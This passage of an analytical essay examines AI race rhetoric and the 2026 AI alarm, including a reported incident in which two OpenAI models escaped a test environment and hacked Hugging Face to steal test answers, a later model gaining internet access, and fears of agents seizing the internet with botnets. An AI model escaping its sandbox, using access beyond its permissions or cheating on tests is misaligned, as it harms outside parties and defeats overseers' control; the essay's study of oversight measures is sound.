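In the first row, two careful countries will stay careful if each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to do so. If speeches about a race lower that figure to 60 per cent, both will race, although neither wanted to and nothing else has changed. In the second row, such speeches make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right therefore depends partly on whether AGI would give its first owner lasting dominance.

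Warnings about AI can slow or speed up a race between countries, because fear of losing control of AI makes winning less appealing and fear of a rival's AI makes waiting seem riskier. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the reason the Biden administration limited chip exports to China in 2022, and Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the limits, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The aim of American policy became to keep China from getting AGI first. Companies then cited the same rivalry to argue against regulation. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* says the industry changed its message from shared progress to a contest between nations partly to keep the labs "unencumbered".

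There is reason to doubt that China was racing for AGI in these years. Transformer notes that China's main national AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government had not gathered computing power into one project. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race as mainly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), agree that China does not yet seem intent on superintelligence, and think the United States should avoid provoking China. The Transformer article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his theory. The rivalry also had some basis. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, several Chinese company heads say they want AGI, and a government with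 a secret project would not put it in a published plan.

There is little evidence that talk of an AI race has already changed China's behaviour. The best example in Transformer's account comes from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

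## The AI alarm of 2026

The warnings of 2023 were about what future AI models might do. By the summer of 2026, people who feared losing control of AI could point to something two models had already done. Within eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed that incident, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, and the president of the United States called the danger a hoax.

### The July incident

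On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype.

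Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week after the first disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI how it secures and monitors its tests. Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved, Semafor reported.

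Nobody was physically hurt and the economic damage was small. But OpenAI had plainly underestimated the chance that a model would escape from a test and attack an outside company, and it was slow to notice when one did. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own rules, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this.

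The incident is weaker evidence about extinction. The models were trying to score highly on a test, and there is no evidence in the published accounts that they were seeking power over people. But during a routine task, they did serious things that nobody had asked for. People who worry about extinction expect this kind of failure to become more dangerous as models become more capable.

### A request for brakes

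On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI automates its own development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

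This was a smaller request than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023, but it came from inside the companies. The signatories turned to government because they believed less careful rivals would overtake any company or country that slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had helped to word the statement and that Altman had already discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

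The statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the idea behind it was older than the incident. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, which is almost exactly the statement's claim. Amodei was also complaining about slow government by then. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The incident probably brought the existing proposal more signatures and attention.

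Some state politicians did not wait for Washington. In a letter of 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate among themselves a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought both were too focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

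Several colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

Hubinger's estimate is far above most experts'. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. Hubinger may have seen things at Anthropic that justify a higher figure. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among safety researchers is less informative than it seems.

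Amodei, who had long been worried about AI, published his own warning on 12 September. In January he had written a long essay, covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), to jolt governments, companies and the public, who he thought were underestimating the risks. Yet in that essay he also called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for now wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and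 might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have wasted time, because models were then so weak that researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he believed, models were capable enough to study, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
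- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly supported a slower pace.

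### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had already said most of what Coxon said. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post on X drew 6.1 million views, compared with more than 115 million for Coxon's.

Lichtenberg thinks that anger about data centres had made people more receptive to the alarm. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates. Someone who blames AI companies for a higher bill is probably more willing to believe that they are reckless in other ways.

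He also suggests that there was an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is no evidence for or against what he wrote. It also doesn't show how many agreed. Lichtenberg writes as if more than 100 million accounts had endorsed the warning, but one person can view a post several times, and many must have read it without much concern.

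The July incident gave people an example to recall, which earlier warnings had lacked. It is unclear how much of Coxon's audience knew about it, but politicians certainly did. Within about two days of his post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

### "Hoax"

Donald Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI after the incident and the employees' statement, Semafor reported in July. On 14 September he took the opposite position. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a series of posts in which he dismissed the warnings as a conspiracy against America and his legacy, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and said a slowdown would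 waste the country's lead over China.

That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview and told the audience that robots would not be taking over. Huang also opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so his commercial interest was at least as strong as that of the people giving the warnings.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suspected a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. On this view, the leading companies wanted regulation that would protect them from cheaper rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

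Trump's complaint and Sacks's are hard to reconcile, since rules that crippled the leading companies would be unlikely to protect them. One answer to Trump's question is that a company may accept a costly rule if its rivals have to obey it too. A company might do this because it sincerely fears an accident or because it wants to keep its place in the market, so Anthropic's willingness to accept rules doesn't show which motive it has.

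The claim that somebody manufactured the alarm is much weaker. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and the disclosure embarrassed OpenAI. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He also said that he was worried about what competition would make companies do later, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which a person inventing a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer.

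Amodei could point out that his first step applied to his own company before any other. In January he had also called AI companies themselves a danger, because they control large data centres and can influence enormous numbers of users. But in September he wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up commercial advantage. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present position benefits the leading companies, so critics are right to examine the details of any such agreement.

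Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected in July that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. Outside evaluators would do little to concentrate control of it, since they would inspect only the companies at the frontier. Limits on who may train a powerful model could concentrate control a great deal, depending on where legislators set the threshold.

Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) took Trump's side on China. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman replied to this kind of argument that no competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness. Amodei, more practically, wanted to keep advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with it. The objection about China is still serious for the longer delay he had in mind. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, an American delay of a year or two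 would lose the lead unless China also slowed down or the chip controls held it back. The objection does not apply to letting evaluators into a laboratory, which need not delay anything by more than a few weeks.

### What the polls show

Concern about AI was high in every poll after the warnings, but it had been high before them. Measuring what the alarm changed requires answers to the same question from before and after, and few are available. The figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

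| Americans who | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Are concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Are concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The two-point fall in Quinnipiac's result is small enough to be chance, so the best reading is that nothing changed. The warnings may still have had an effect, because Coxon and Amodei were not talking about daily life. Someone can become frightened of a catastrophe while finding a chatbot as useful or annoying as before.

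YouGov's question is about the right danger, but the two polls are three years apart. They cannot show how much of the increase among liberals came from the September warnings rather than everything else since 2023, including the July incident and Trump's return to office.

Quinnipiac also found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Only 38 per cent were very concerned. The 73 per cent figure made the headline, but without an earlier poll that used the same wording, it cannot show that concern has risen. The question is also easy to agree with, because "could potentially" covers even a tiny chance.

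People's policy preferences are clearer. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In an October poll for the Associated Press, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

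These preferences are moderate for people who have just heard that everyone may die. From Sunstein's account of frightened people, we would expect more demand for a ban. Perhaps many respondents were less frightened than the 73 per cent figure implies, or they like what AI does for them. Pollsters did not ask them to give up anything in particular, so their support for a slowdown might shrink if it meant waiting longer for a medicine.

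In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Reed Albergotti (2026) warned that people who blindly believed predictions of extinction would miss real risks to the economy and society. The public does not seem to have missed them. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people worried about a distant danger and still worried about nearer ones.

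The party divide is the most worrying result. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In October, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In 2023, conservatives had been slightly more worried than liberals about the end of humanity. Trump's posts may have widened the gap, but nobody can say by how much without party figures from the week before the posts.

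The parties still agree on more than these figures suggest. If three in ten Americans are Republicans, then more than half of Republicans would have supported independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll even if everyone who did not support them was a Republican. The parties disagree mostly about how serious the danger is, and much less about whether companies should face outside checks.

British opinion also shifted, as YouGov reported in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings. None of these polls measured how important people considered AI compared with problems such as prices or health care. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that he expected driverless trucks to take his job, mentioned *The Terminator*, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. People who feel this powerless may express alarm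 to a pollster but never write to their representative.

### What companies and governments did

Dates help separate the causes, since Coxon's post cannot explain anything before 8 September and the Hugging Face incident cannot explain anything before July. The last column of the table gives the most likely main cause, although several causes often worked together.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Most likely cause |
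|---|---|---|
| Federal limits on releasing new Anthropic and OpenAI models | Imposed before the July disclosure, later eased for Anthropic | Officials' concern about the models' abilities |
| OpenAI's slower work on Astra and two-week training pause | Done in August | Cybersecurity concerns and the July incident |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | At work in Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | July incident and earlier plans |
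| US-China hotline for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Diplomacy, probably helped by the incident |
| OpenAI's second pause and new safety rules | Pause over, rules in force | Further incidents |
| Federal law on testing the strongest models | Only proposed | Earlier plans, with new public support |
| Agreed limits on the pace of AI | Only proposed | Faster progress and the July incident |

The federal government took its most drastic steps before the public alarm began. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these decisions as opaque and guided by few rules. They show that an administration hostile to AI regulation would restrict a model that its own officials thought dangerous, even without pressure from voters.

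OpenAI took its measures soon after its own accidents. In August it slowed work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and announced a two-week pause in some of its training. After another research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause suggests that its summer precautions had not been enough.

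OpenAI set out its new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review and a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) before staff or the public can use a new model. The rules have already delayed a release. OpenAI shelved a version of Astra due in October after it fell short in alignment tests, and released a later version in mid-November. A delay of several weeks is a small drawback if it prevents the release of a model that failed its tests.

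Public alarm may have sped up the promise of outside evaluators, which came four days after Coxon's post. But Amodei gave the July incident as a reason for the promise, and days before his essay OpenAI had published a long text in favour of mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment, so the companies were already moving in this direction. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. The important question now is whether a company will let them publish a finding that embarrasses it.

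The White House did more than Trump's posts suggest. In the month he called the danger a hoax, his administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says a later document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither is a law, and the hotline is useful only if each government will admit accidents to the other.

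Congress passed none of the laws that campaigners wanted. On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was too imprecise and that it would rewrite it. The draft gives some support to those who suspected the company wanted rules on its own terms.

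In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

State governments acted mainly on other grievances. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed data centres, but over the summer they moved to pause or restrict them. Local opposition explains this better than fear of extinction. Other issues also largely outweighed such fear in the midterm elections on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong legislation had become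 much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Preparation or distortion?

Most of what companies and governments did by December looks like useful preparation. Suppose five companies each take in ten evaluators at $500,000 a year per person, a total of $25 million, and that the attack Amodei fears would cost $200 billion. The evaluators would be worth their pay if they cut the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one in 8,000. A reduction of that size seems easy to believe after an incident that the company responsible was slow to recognise. Keeping models in training off the internet is similarly cheap, and people can see the point of it without thinking extinction likely.

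Delaying AI by a year is a much harder case. About 60 million people die each year, and Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, delaying it by a year would lead to 3 million more deaths. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 per cent if progress is rapid and 0.08 per cent if it is slow. That difference amounts to about 7 million expected deaths.

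On these numbers the delay is worthwhile, but that conclusion could easily change. It reverses if AI would prevent one death in five. The experts were also comparing rapid progress with slow progress, and a one-year delay would probably remove only part of the difference. Counting dangers after 2030, or the loss of all future generations, would strengthen the case for waiting. People who agree about the July incident can therefore reasonably disagree about a slowdown, and the case for one depends heavily on whether researchers would use the time well.

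So far the alarm has led to nothing like Germany's decision to close its reactors, and no government has banned a widely used AI system because of it. The clearest distortion is political, because Trump treated a technical question as a test of loyalty. If Republicans come to regard safety testing as a Democratic cause, each new administration may undo the last one's rules, as Trump did with Joe Biden's executive order in 2025. The people giving the warnings bear some responsibility too. The claim that AI could kill everyone within four years goes far beyond what the evidence from Hugging Face alone supports, and it gave opponents an easy target.

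Fear seems to have achieved less than its supporters or critics might expect. Most of the concrete measures resulted from incidents and plans that predated Coxon's post. His post drew attention from both parties and may make a law easier to pass in 2027, but the new Congress does not sit until January, and public attention to earlier dangers faded within months or a few years.

Amodei's forecast will be difficult to check. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, but he said only that AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet by then. If they never do, he may have been wrong about their abilities, or the new safeguards may have worked. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help settle this by measuring, in a sealed environment, how close each new model comes to having this ability, and publishing the results before the period ends.
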